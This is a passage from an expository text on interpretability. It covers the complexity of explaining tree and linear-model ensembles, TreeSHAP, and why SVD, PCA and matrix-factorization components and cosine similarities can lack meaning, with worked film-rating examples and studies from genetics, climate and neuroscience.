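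The class $\Sigma_2^P$ contains problems with one more layer of search. For example, to show that a small sufficient reason exists, one can propose a set of features, but checking that set is itself a coNP problem. The class #P contains problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in each of these classes, except P, have no fast method, and the results below assume this.

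### One model compared with many

The table gives the complexity of each question for a single model and for an ensemble of any number of models. The results hold for both plain and weighted majority votes.

| Question | One tree | Ensemble of trees | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest change | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
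| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley value | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

Most of these questions are easy for one tree because a program can visit the leaves one by one. It tests a sufficient reason by deleting the branches that conflict with the fixed values and looking for a remaining leaf with a different prediction. It finds the smallest change by counting how many of the patient's features would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite prediction. The exception is finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-complete even for one tree because the program has to choose among sets of features, and each choice rules out different leaves.

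That same question is easy for a linear model. The program works out how far each feature could push the score towards the opposite prediction, and fixes the features that could push it furthest first. Counting completions is harder for a linear model than for a tree, but only when the weights have many digits. When the weights are small whole numbers, as in Rudin's scoring systems, a program can count completions quickly by keeping a table of possible totals. For ensembles of linear models, counting remains #P-hard even with such small weights.

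So which single model is easier to explain depends on the question. But in every row, moving from one model to an ensemble makes the question harder or leaves it equally hard.

For neural networks, there is no gap in computational difficulty between explaining an ensemble and explaining a single model, which is already hard. A program can quickly merge several networks into one by placing them side by side and adding a final layer that takes the vote, so an ensemble of networks is itself a network.

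Other researchers had already proved some of the table's entries, but one earlier proof needed repair. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) gives the same $\Sigma_2^P$ result for random forests. Its proof adds special variables and assumes that every small sufficient reason contains only these variables. Bassan and colleagues noticed that a sufficient reason could also include the original variables, so they proved the result in a different way.

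### Why small trees do not help

Keeping every tree small does not fix the problem, as a construction by Izza and Marques-Silva shows. The construction starts with a list of $n$ rules, each with three conditions, such as "A is present, B is absent and C is present". Deciding whether every possible case satisfies at least one rule is a standard coNP-complete problem.

We can turn the list into a forest by building one tree per rule, with four leaves, that votes yes only when all three of the rule's conditions hold, and then adding $n-1$ trees that vote yes for everyone. The forest has $2n-1$ trees and a majority is $n$, so it predicts yes whenever at least one rule applies. With three rules, for example, the two constant trees supply two of the three votes needed, and any rule that applies supplies the third.

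If the forest predicts yes for a patient, the empty set is a sufficient reason for that prediction exactly when the forest predicts yes for everyone. Checking this is the original problem about the rules. A program that could always check sufficient reasons quickly, even if only for forests of four-leaf trees, could therefore solve every problem in coNP quickly. Bassan and colleagues extend the construction to linear models, each of which can also represent one rule, and prove that all five questions stay hard when the base models have constant size.

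Trees that test only one condition are an exception. A plain vote among them, like the one on 21 risk factors, reduces to a scoring system, for which all five questions are easy to answer. The hard cases are forests whose trees combine conditions.

### Why a few trees are manageable

Limiting the number of trees helps more. If a forest has $k$ trees with at most $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations of one leaf from each tree. A program can go through them all and discard those whose paths contradict each other. Each remaining combination describes a group of cases that all get the same votes.

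These groups never overlap, because any two combinations use different leaves of at least one tree, and no case can reach two leaves of the same tree. The program can therefore add up the probabilities of the groups that get a yes, which gives the forest's expected output. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, for independent features, computing Shapley values is exactly as hard as computing this expected output. Shapley values are therefore also tractable when the number of trees is fixed. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is again the exception, since it is NP-hard even for one tree.

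The problem is tractable only in a weak sense, because the number of trees is in the exponent. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations of leaves, which is manageable. Ten trees with eight leaves each have about a billion, and ten trees with 64 leaves each have about $10^{18}$. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Bassan and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can have a running time that is a fixed power of the model's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of trees.

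They advise practitioners who care about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. This is sound advice for limiting worst-case running time, and as few as ten trees can capture most of the gain from averaging. But the method above offers no useful guarantee for an ordinary forest of 100 trees, and deeper trees are harder for a person to read.

### Two linear models and the subset-sum problem

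Explaining an ensemble of even two linear models is computationally hard. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a target $T$.

Suppose four yes/no features determine which of the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 11 are included in a sum. Including every number satisfies the rule "the sum is at least 16", and including none satisfies "the sum is at most 16". To satisfy both rules, we have to search for a subset that sums to exactly 16, such as $5+11$ or $3+5+8$. If we change the target to 17, each rule is still just as easy to satisfy alone, but no subset satisfies both, because the possible sums jump from 16 to 19.

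Bassan and colleagues turn this into a vote between two linear models, each using the opposite of one of the two rules. One votes yes if the sum is at most $T-1$, the other if it is at least $T+1$, and a tie counts as yes. The ensemble therefore predicts yes for every sum except $T$. With $T=17$ it predicts yes for everyone, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for any prediction. With $T=16$ the empty set is not sufficient, because a case with a sum of 16 gets a no. Checking a sufficient reason for two linear models is therefore as hard as ruling out a subset sum.

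Finding the smallest change is also hard for two models, which can be proved using a version of the problem in which the subset must have a given size. The hardness proof for the smallest sufficient reason needs five models, while the proofs for counting and Shapley values need only one.

These results are limited because subset-sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. With small whole numbers, a program can list every reachable sum, or every reachable pair of totals for two scoring systems. Two scoring systems of the kind Rudin describes would therefore pose no difficulty for a computer.

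The hardness also depends on each model turning its score into a vote before the ensemble combines them. In the proof, the first model's score is $T - \tfrac12 - \text{sum}$ and the second's is $\text{sum} - T - \tfrac12$. If the ensemble added the scores instead of the votes, the total would be −1 for every case, so no search would be needed.

### Why some Shapley values are fast

The table lists Shapley values for tree ensembles as #P-hard. This seems to conflict with common practice, where TreeSHAP, an algorithm described in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), computes them exactly and quickly. A direct calculation would consider all $2^M$ subsets of the $M$ features. TreeSHAP instead moves down each tree once, tracking what share of the subsets of each size reaches each leaf. This takes on the order of $TLD^2$ steps for $T$ trees with at most $L$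 leaves and depth $D$, or about 230,000 for 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the factor $D^2$ to $D$.

TreeSHAP can treat the trees separately because the Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of the individual trees' Shapley values. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) relies on the same property to extend its calculations from one tree to an ensemble. The property helps when the model's output is the total or average of the trees' outputs, but not once the model converts the total into a yes or no.

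For the heart disease forest, the table below compares the patient's Shapley values for the number of yes votes, which TreeSHAP's approach can handle tree by tree, with those for the forest's final decision.

| Feature | Number of yes votes | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | +0.75 | +0.40 |
| Blocked arteries | +0.50 | +0.32 |
| Poor circulation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Weight of 70 | −0.38 | −0.06 |

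In the vote count, the patient's weight counts against heart disease three quarters as much as the blocked arteries count for it. In the final decision, weight counts less than a fifth as much as the arteries. Only tree 2 uses weight, and losing that tree's vote doesn't change the decision if the other two trees vote yes.

The link between Shapley values and expected outputs explains why one column is much easier to compute. The expected number of yes votes is the sum of the trees' separate expectations. How often a majority votes yes depends on which trees vote yes together, so computing it is a counting problem.

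In appendices that support this reading, Bassan and colleagues extend their results to "soft" voting, in which each base model gives a probability but the ensemble still compares the average with a threshold and returns a yes or no. They also warn that results on Shapley values may differ for regression, noting that these values are easy to compute for a linear regression but can be intractable for a linear classifier. The #P-hardness result therefore does not contradict TreeSHAP. A hospital can quickly get exact Shapley values for a predicted length of stay. If it uses a vote to decide whom to admit, it can get exact values for the score behind the vote, but those values may misstate what mattered to the decision.

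Even for the score, exact values are not unique, because they depend on how TreeSHAP fills in unknown features. One version follows the proportions of training cases that took each branch, while another draws values from a reference data set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give different answers whenever features are correlated, as age and blood pressure are.

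### What solvers can do with real forests

A hardness result means that no program can explain every forest quickly, but the proofs use forests built to encode logic problems. Forests trained on real data may be much easier to explain. Izza and Marques-Silva tested this with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

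They translated every path of every tree into a condition, and added a condition requiring the vote to go against the original prediction. If the solver finds no case that meets these conditions with certain features fixed at the patient's values, those features are a sufficient reason for the prediction. A simple way to shorten the reason is to start with all the features fixed and release them one at a time, leaving each one free if the rest are still sufficient. The result is irreducible: no feature can be dropped from it without making it insufficient.

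An irreducible reason isn't always the smallest. Suppose a model predicts yes for anyone with A, or with both B and C, and a patient has all three. The program ends with B and C if it tries dropping A first, but with A alone if it tries B first. Verifying that a reason is irreducible is also hard in the worst case, because the program must confirm both that the reason is sufficient (a coNP problem) and that every smaller version fails (an NP problem).

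Izza and Marques-Silva trained forests of 100 trees on 32 public data sets, with tree depths from three to eight, and ran the solver on a laptop. On all but three data sets, the solver averaged less than a second per prediction. The slowest cases came from data sets with many classes. On a letter-recognition data set with 26 classes, it averaged 1.61 seconds and took at most 6.91 seconds. The solver was about 14 times faster on average than Anchor, a popular explanation method that does not guarantee that its reasons are sufficient.

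This is good evidence that exact explanations are practical for forests of moderate size. However, the data sets had at most 64 features, and the trees were fairly shallow. The solver also looked for irreducible reasons, so its speed is little evidence of how quickly the smallest ones can be found.

*Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* proposes a less demanding kind of explanation, the "majority reason", in which the fixed features must settle the votes of more than half the trees, considering each tree separately. A program can check this quickly. Any set that passes is a sufficient reason, but it may contain features that the forest doesn't need, because different majorities can produce the same prediction in different cases. Finding the smallest majority reason is NP-complete, which is one layer of search easier than finding the smallest sufficient reason.

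### Computable and understandable explanations

An explanation can be quick to compute but hard to use. A tree with 10,000 leaves counts as interpretable for four of the five questions, but nobody could keep it in mind. A sufficient reason with 30 features may take a fraction of a second to compute and still help a doctor very little. The definition of a sufficient reason also covers every combination of feature values, including patients who could not exist, so a reason may need extra features just to rule them out. Bassan and colleagues mention restricting the definition to realistic cases as a possible extension.

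If no program can efficiently answer a question for every ensemble of some kind, then a person working through the models by hand has no reliable shortcut either. Each of the two linear models in the subset-sum proof could fit on an index card, and anyone could add up the numbers to work out the prediction for a given case, so the pair is simulatable in Lipton's terms. But with 60 long numbers on each card, the same person could not tell whether the pair ever predicts "no".

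## Why the components of a singular value decomposition need not mean anything

The models so far have predicted from variables that a person can name, such as age or an oxygen reading. Many accurate models first compress hundreds of variables into a few summaries, called components, and predict from those. A linear model on three components is small, but it isn't decomposable in Lipton's sense unless someone can say what each component stands for. Components are standardly computed with the singular value decomposition (SVD), and they often don't stand for anything.

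### Two tastes and three films

Suppose film 1 is a comedy, film 3 is a thriller, and film 2 is a bit of both. A comedy fan likes the first two films, and a thriller fan likes the last two. With 1 for "likes" and 0 for "no interest", their ratings form a matrix with one row per viewer:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The SVD factors any matrix into three others, $A = U S V^T$. Each column of $V$ is a direction, with one weight per film. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. $S$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each direction. $U$ holds each viewer's weight on each direction.

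For these two viewers, the directions are proportional to $(1,2,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, with singular values $\sqrt 3$ and 1. The comedy fan's ratings are half the first vector plus half the second, and the thriller fan's are half the first minus half the second. The SVD therefore reproduces the ratings perfectly, even though neither direction matches either viewer's taste.

The decomposition's first direction is $(1,2,1)$ because this direction maximises the sum of the viewers' squared scores along it. With directions scaled to length 1, the sum is 3 for $(1,2,1)$, which is a compromise between the two fans' tastes. The sum is lower for either fan's own taste, for example 2.5 for the comedy taste $(1,1,0)$.

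Compression means keeping the first $k$ directions and dropping the rest, which leaves a matrix of rank $k$ (one whose rows all combine the same $k$ directions). With $k=1$, both viewers' ratings become $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$. The total squared error is 1, which equals $\sigma_2^2$. The Eckart-Young theorem guarantees that no other matrix of rank $k$ does better:

$$\|A-B\|^2 \;\ge\; \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2 \quad \text{for every } B \text{ of rank at most } k,$$

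where the left side adds up the squared errors over all entries.

The proof uses the fact that the rows of $B$ lie in a space of at most $k$ dimensions. For a given space, the best $B$ projects each row of $A$ onto it. By Pythagoras, minimising the squared error then means maximising the sum of the squared lengths of the projected rows. That sum is $\sum_i c_i\sigma_i^2$, where $c_i$ is the share of direction $i$ that lies inside the space. Each $c_i$ is at most 1 and together they add up to at most $k$, so the largest possible value is the sum of the $k$ largest $\sigma_i^2$.

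Principal component analysis (PCA) is a singular value decomposition done after subtracting each column's average, so the sums of squares become variances. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define the first component as the direction of greatest variance, and each later component as the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones.

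### The theorem does not single out the components

Eckart-Young is about the product of the factors. It gives no reason to prefer one set of factors over another with the same product. The matrix $A$ is also "one unit of comedy taste for the first viewer and one unit of thriller taste for the second", with zero error. More generally, for any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $R$,

$$U_k S_k V_k^T = (U_k S_k R)(R^{-1} V_k^T),$$

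so infinitely many sets of components give the same compressed matrix. This is rotation freedom. The SVD settles on one set by insisting on right angles and an order of size, neither of which comes from the viewers.

Predictive accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the comedy fan spends \$2 a week on popcorn and the thriller fan spends nothing. In terms of tastes, only comedy matters. But a regression on the viewers' shares of $(1,2,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ gives both components a weight of 2, since $2(0.5)+2(0.5)=2$ and $2(0.5)-2(0.5)=0$. Someone reading those weights might conclude that general enthusiasm for films and a preference for comedies over thrillers are equally important. The two regressions make identical predictions for any new viewer who mixes the two tastes, so no test on such viewers could tell them apart. (This holds for ordinary linear regression. A decision tree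 that splits on components does depend on which set it receives.)

If two more comedy fans join, making three comedy fans and one thriller fan, the directions move to about $(1, 1.22, 0.22)$ and $(1, -0.55, -1.55)$, even though nobody's taste has changed. At a cinema with three thriller fans and one comedy fan, the first component would be about $(0.22, 1.22, 1)$. A researcher comparing "component 1" at the two cinemas would mostly be comparing their audiences.

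Subtracting the averages first, as PCA does, fixes this problem when there are only two kinds of fan. PCA returns $(1,0,-1)$ for any mix of the two, because two points always lie on one line. That direction describes how the fans differ, but it isn't either fan's taste. With a third kind of viewer, the components generally depend on the mix again.

### Mixing, right angles and variance

The direction $(1,2,1)$ involves all three films, although no viewer likes all three. A person can still read three weights, but a component in genetics may have thousands. *rCUR* (Bodor, Csabai and colleagues, 2012), which presents software for an alternative method, describes such directions as mathematical abstractions that are hard to interpret in terms of the subject. It cites an earlier paper on gene activity that called them "completely artificial".

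Their alternative, the CUR decomposition, approximates a matrix using some of its own columns and rows. By the Eckart-Young theorem, it can't have a lower squared error than an SVD of the same rank, but each column or row it keeps refers to something real, such as a gene. In data on 31 soft-tissue tumours, Bodor and colleagues kept 27 of the 5,520 genes, choosing those that contributed most to the leading SVD directions. A plot made from those 27 genes separated the three tumour types about as well as one made from the full set, judging by eye.

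Even using fewer variables, the directions would still have to be at right angles. The comedy and thriller tastes overlap on film 2, which puts them 60 degrees apart, so the SVD can never return both. Adding comedy fans brings the first direction as close as we like to $(1,1,0)$, but the second then approaches $(-1,1,2)$, which is what remains of the thriller taste after removing its overlap with the comedy taste. If we read this second direction as a taste, it describes people who dislike comedies, whereas the real thriller fan is indifferent to them.

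Something similar probably happens with electricity grids. *Open data base analysis of scaling and spatio-temporal properties* (2020) applies PCA to grid frequency recordings from several places in Europe. In the first component the whole grid moves together, in the second the east swings against the west, and in the third the north swings against the south. The paper interprets these patterns as physical oscillations between regions, but after comparing them with a more detailed study, it concludes that each component is probably an overlap of several real oscillations.

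Ranking directions by variance also makes the result depend on the units. If viewers rate film 3 out of 10 and the others out of 1, the thriller fan's row becomes $(0,1,10)$ and the first SVD direction is almost entirely film 3. Analysts often rescale every variable to have the same variance, which is reasonable, but the data don't determine that choice either.

Large variance can also come from something irrelevant. In scalp recordings of electrical activity, a component that clearly separates two experimental conditions may reflect the motor cortex or leftover eye and muscle movements. *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026) recommends looking at the component's weight on each sensor to tell which. A direction with little variance may also be the one that matters. When we keep only $(1,2,1)$ from the SVD of the first two viewers, the comedy fan and the thriller fan become identical, so no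 model trained on the compressed ratings could predict who buys popcorn.

Finally, the sign of a component is arbitrary, so $(1,0,-1)$ and $(-1,0,1)$ are equally good. Rerunning the analysis can therefore turn "patients with high scores on component 2" into "patients with low scores", which is harmless once a user knows that signs can flip.

### What happens when singular values nearly tie

Suppose now that film 3 is a documentary. One viewer likes the first two films, $(1,1,0)$, and two viewers like only the documentary, $(0,0,1)$. These tastes are at right angles, and each accounts for a sum of squares of 2, so neither direction has to come first. The SVD could return the two tastes, but $(1,1,1.41)$ and $(1,1,-1.41)$ are equally valid, as is any other orthogonal pair in the same plane.

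Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties are almost as bad. If one documentary fan raises their rating of film 1 from 0 to 0.1, the tie breaks and the data determine the SVD's directions, which are $(1, 0.93, 1.34)$ and $(1, 1.07, -1.49)$. Both blend the tastes about evenly. With three comedy fans and one documentary fan, the sums of squares are 6 and 1, and the same change only moves the first direction from $(1,1,0)$ to about $(1,1,0.02)$.

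The angle of rotation $\theta$ follows from

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{a-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the sums of squares along the two original directions and $c$ is the sum of the products of the viewers' scores on them. In the near tie, $2c = 0.141$ and $a-b = 0.005$, so the components turn by 44 degrees. In the well-separated case $a-b$ is about 5, and they turn by less than one degree.

Climate scientists often run into this problem because they use PCA to identify recurring patterns in air pressure. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, 2026) examines winter pressure over the North Atlantic, where the second component, known as the East Atlantic pattern, explains 14.9% of the variance and the third, the Scandinavian pattern, explains 11.5%. In some simulations the two swap order, even between runs of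 the same climate model that differ only slightly in starting conditions.

By a common rule of thumb, the sampling error of a component's variance is roughly that variance times $\sqrt{2/N}$, where $N$ is the number of independent observations. With 44 winters, the error for the second component is about 3.2 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap of 3.4 points.

Two patterns in the Southern Hemisphere differ by only one percentage point in the variance they explain. Shields and colleagues found that the share of runs in which these patterns swapped order ranged from 0% to 93% across 17 climate models, though they warn that the rates depend heavily on sampling. The leading North Atlantic component is much more stable. They computed it separately for overlapping 100-year windows in three simulations, and 88%, 88% and 100% of the correlations between windows were above 0.8. For the Scandinavian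 pattern, the figures were 44%, 34% and 30%.

A compression can be stable even when its individual components are not. *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) repeats PCA on random resamples of overnight brain recordings. The first component barely changes. The second and third change a lot more, but mostly because components 2 to 4 rotate among themselves. A prediction that uses all four may therefore change very little, but an explanation that relies on the meaning of component 3 is unreliable.

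### Waves from data without waves

Components 2 to 4 in the sleep recordings all look like oscillations. The paper uses the resamples to argue that the oscillation in component 2 is not an artifact. But PCA can produce stable oscillations from data that contain none, as the film example shows.

Line up ten films from pure comedy to pure thriller, and let nine viewers each like two neighbouring films. The SVD's direction $j$ then gives film $m$ a weight proportional to

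$$\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi j\,(m-\tfrac12)}{10}\right).$$

The first direction is half a wave, the second a full wave, the third a wave and a half, and so on. Their squared singular values start at 3.90, 3.62 and 3.18, so longer waves come first. Using three films instead of ten gives $(1,2,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ again. Each viewer likes a single short block of films, so nobody's taste oscillates along the row.

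Shinn (2023), in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, showed that this is a general problem. PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that occur at slightly different moments, even when the signals contain no oscillation.

The reason is easiest to see when time runs in a circle, like the hours of a day. Suppose the covariance between times $s$ and $t$ depends only on the gap between them, as $c(s-t)$. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a cosine wave with a whole number of cycles gives

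$$\sum_t c(s-t)\cos(\omega t) = \Big(\sum_h c(h)\cos(\omega h)\Big)\cos(\omega s).$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is a principal component and the constant is its variance. This holds whatever the shape of $c$. If the data are smooth, slow waves have the largest constants. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the corresponding link for physical systems on a grid that behave the same everywhere.

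In a few lines of code, Konstantin (2012) draws 50 random numbers, repeats each five times to make a jagged signal, and produces 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts. The leading components are smooth sine and cosine waves that look nothing like the signal. In a similar test, *Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* (2025) builds data from six shifted copies of one pulse. The six components from ordinary PCA are complicated and reveal little about the pulse, while a version of PCA designed to find shifted copies recovers it accurately.

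In a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording compare PCA on smooth data to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. Many different signals look alike after such a filter, and very different datasets can likewise have similar components, so it's hard to trace a component back to a particular origin. They recommend choosing a model whose assumptions fit how the data arose, such as one that tolerates shifts or doesn't require components to be at right angles to each other. But they don't think flexibility is enough on its own. One method designed to find rotating patterns in brain activity has found rotations that weren't there. They conclude that any result of this kind is "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

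A phantom oscillation would reappear in new recordings from the same source, because they are just as smooth. For the same reason, stability across resamples can't show that the sleep oscillation is real.

Two better clues that a component is meaningful are that it breaks the pattern smoothness alone would produce and that outside evidence supports it. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the signature of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper applies PCA to a neural network's internal representation of atomic nuclei and finds that the first two components separate even from odd numbers of protons. Even-odd alternation is the highest possible frequency on whole numbers, so smoothness alone would put it last. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that even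 a random walk produces neat curves with turning points when its components are plotted against each other. The paper treats a trend in its own plots as meaningful only because a separate measure of error shows the same trend.

### Genetic maps and ancient migrations

The best-known dispute over such patterns concerns human history. From the late 1970s, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues applied PCA to genetic data from many populations and drew each component as a map. They interpreted the smooth gradients in the maps of Europe as traces of ancient expansions, such as the spread of farming.

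*Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that similar maps arise without any expansion. If people mostly have children with others who live nearby, genetic similarity falls smoothly with distance. The populations then resemble the viewers who like neighbouring films, and PCA produces gradients and waves. A gradient across Europe is therefore weak evidence for a particular migration, though it isn't evidence against one, since an expansion can also leave a gradient.

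Even then, the gradient may not show which way people travelled. François and colleagues later simulated the spread of farmers across Europe, with varying amounts of interbreeding with the hunter-gatherers already there. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* reports that the gradient was often perpendicular to the direction of expansion. A gene variant that is common among settlers at the advancing edge can spread over all the land they go on to occupy. This creates neighbouring strips of territory that run in the direction of expansion and differ genetically, and the largest differences are across the strips.

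The components in these studies do reflect where people live. In *The Genetic Structure of the Swedish Population*, latitude accounts for 54% of the variance in the first component. *Genomic landscape and fine-scale population structure of Helicobacter pylori across China* finds a similar match for a stomach bacterium, with longitude accounting for 44% of the variance in the first component and latitude for 45% in the second. But a match with geography does not show that a particular migration caused the component.

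McVean (2009), in *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis*, shows that a sample's position on the components follows from the average time back to a common ancestor for each pair of genomes. Migration, isolation and mixing all affect those times, so a specific theory of history predicts a specific plot. But the plot is not enough to identify the history, because two histories with the same average times give the same plot. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, model the effect of geographic distance and correct the maps for it.

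### When components do match real structure

Components can still be meaningful. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) states when PCA recovers the true directions behind a dataset, assuming that independent sources combine linearly. The directions must be orthogonal and their variances must all differ. PCA then finds them up to sign, apart from sampling error and noise. If some variances are equal, it recovers only the directions whose variances are unique. For a similar reason, the SVD of the three comedy fans and one documentary fan returns exactly $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, since the two groups' tastes don't overlap and their sums of squares, 6 and 1, differ.

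An analyst can check, at least roughly, whether the variances differ. Checking whether the causes are orthogonal is harder, because the components are always orthogonal, even when the causes are not. The analyst has to rely on knowledge of the subject to justify assuming that the causes are orthogonal.

Dyer and Kording call PCA ideal for Gaussian data (data that follow a multivariate bell curve) because it extracts all their structure. That's correct as a description of the data, but the components need not be causes. Overlapping causes and orthogonal ones can produce exactly the same bell curve, and when they do, we can't determine from the data alone which kind produced it.

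In physics, researchers can often compare a component with a known mechanism, which gives the component its meaning. *Fast Single Nitrogen-Vacancy Center Ramsey Characterization using a Physics-Informed Neural Network* (2026) studies a defect in diamond whose light output oscillates during a measurement. To interpret each component, the paper adds it to the average signal, subtracts it, and examines what changes. The first component mainly shifts the overall light level, while the second changes the pattern of oscillation in a way consistent with different arrangements of nearby carbon-13 atoms. *Mapping intrinsic electromechanical responses at the nanoscale* obtains a clear physical interpretation by combining PCA with a model of a simple harmonic oscillator, and its calculations run about 10,000 times faster than fitting that model at every point of the image.

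Labels from outside the analysis can also help interpret components when there is no equation. Bodor and colleagues revisit a study of gene activity in 5,372 human samples, in which the first component separated blood-related tissue from other tissue and the second followed malignancy. The samples came from many laboratories with different aims and methods, which makes it less likely that one laboratory's practices created the pattern. Both trends remained when Bodor and colleagues repeated the analysis with 250 of the roughly 22,300 measurements. But with hundreds of tissue types and disease states to choose from, some label will fit almost any component. A match is therefore more convincing if the researchers chose the label before they saw the plot.

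## Factor models trained to predict, and constraints that make them readable

An SVD needs a complete matrix, but a film recommendation company's ratings matrix is nearly empty because most viewers have rated only a few titles. The missing ratings are the ones the company wants to predict. Such companies often use factor models, which learn a few numbers for each viewer and each film from the known ratings alone. Training these numbers to predict what people will like doesn't guarantee that they line up with people's tastes, because accurate prediction leaves much of the SVD's rotation freedom in place. An analyst who wants readable factors has to add a constraint that removes this freedom.

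### A model of ratings

In the model that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe, each viewer $u$ has a list of numbers $p_u$ and each film $i$ has a list $q_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100. The predicted rating is their dot product:

$$\hat r_{ui} = q_i \cdot p_u = \sum_f q_{if}\, p_{uf}.$$

If factor 1 stood for comedy, $q_{i1}$ would measure how comic the film is and $p_{u1}$ how much the viewer enjoys comedy. Training chooses all the lists together to minimise

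$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} \big(r_{ui} - q_i\cdot p_u\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda\Big(\sum_u \|p_u\|^2 + \sum_i \|q_i\|^2\Big).$$

The sum on the left covers only the ratings that exist. The penalty on the right discourages large numbers. Without it, the model could fit a viewer's three ratings perfectly with a list of extreme numbers that predicts everything else badly. Analysts choose $\lambda$ by testing values on held-back ratings.

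A common training program takes one known rating at a time and adjusts the viewer's list and the film's list. Suppose a viewer has the list $(1, 0)$, a film has $(0.6, 0.2)$, and the true rating is 1. The prediction is 0.6, so the error is 0.4. With a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the film's list moves to $(0.634, 0.198)$. The program repeats this many times for every rating, without using any information about what the films are like.

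In practice, the factors only have to account for what simpler terms don't explain. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 less than the average viewer. The starting prediction is therefore 3.9, and the dot product raises or lowers it to reflect how much *Titanic* suits Joe's particular tastes.

### What the penalty leaves free

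Put the viewers' lists in the rows of a matrix $U$ and the films' lists in the rows of $V$, so that the predictions are $UV^T$. These factors have the same freedom as the SVD's components, since for any invertible matrix $M$,

$$UV^T = (UM)(M^{-1}V^T).$$

Both versions make the same predictions, even for pairs with no rating yet.

The penalty rules out some versions. If $M$ doubles the viewers' numbers on factor 1, it halves the films' numbers, and the penalty on that factor goes from $a+b$ to $4a+b/4$, where $a$ and $b$ are the original sums of squares for viewers and films. Only one scaling minimizes the total. But if $M$ is a rotation, every list keeps the same sum of squares, so the penalty does not change and every rotation of a trained model is an equally good solution.

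The penalty can also rule out the version we want. Take the comedy fan with ratings $(1,1,0)$ and the thriller fan with $(0,1,1)$. Describing them by their tastes fits the ratings exactly, with a penalty of at least $4\sqrt2 \approx 5.66$ (times $\lambda$), however the description is scaled. The SVD's directions, suitably scaled, also fit exactly, but with a penalty of only $2(\sqrt3+1) \approx 5.46$ (times $\lambda$). All rotations of that solution have the same penalty, so none of them can be the pair of tastes. A model trained on these ratings would therefore blend the two tastes, even though separating them fits equally well.

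### When "similar" films are not similar

People also use factor lists to find similar films. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rotations don't affect it, but *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that it can still be arbitrary, depending on the penalty used in training.

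They compared the usual penalty with one on the size of the product $UV^T$. The product penalty depends only on the predictions, so it allows any rescaling of the factors as well as any rotation. In the SVD's directions, the three films have lists of the form $(a, b)$, $(2a, 0)$ and $(a, -b)$. The cosine similarity of the comedy and the thriller is

$$\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

Under the product penalty we can choose any positive $a$ and $b$, as long as the viewers' lists change to compensate. The similarity is 0.8 when $a = 3b$ and −0.8 when $b = 3a$, but the predictions are the same. Steck and colleagues show that when a model has as many factors as items, one permitted rescaling makes the similarity between any two different items exactly zero.

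The usual penalty gives a unique answer for each $\lambda$, but the answer changes with $\lambda$, which analysts choose for predictive accuracy. For our two viewers, the similarity between the comedy and the thriller is −0.25 when $\lambda = 0.1$ and +0.47 when $\lambda = 0.9$. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique answer is a good measure of resemblance.

They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of one model gave very different results for which items belonged together. According to earlier experiments they cite, the product penalty predicts held-out data better than the usual one, so the more accurate model in that comparison had less meaningful similarities.

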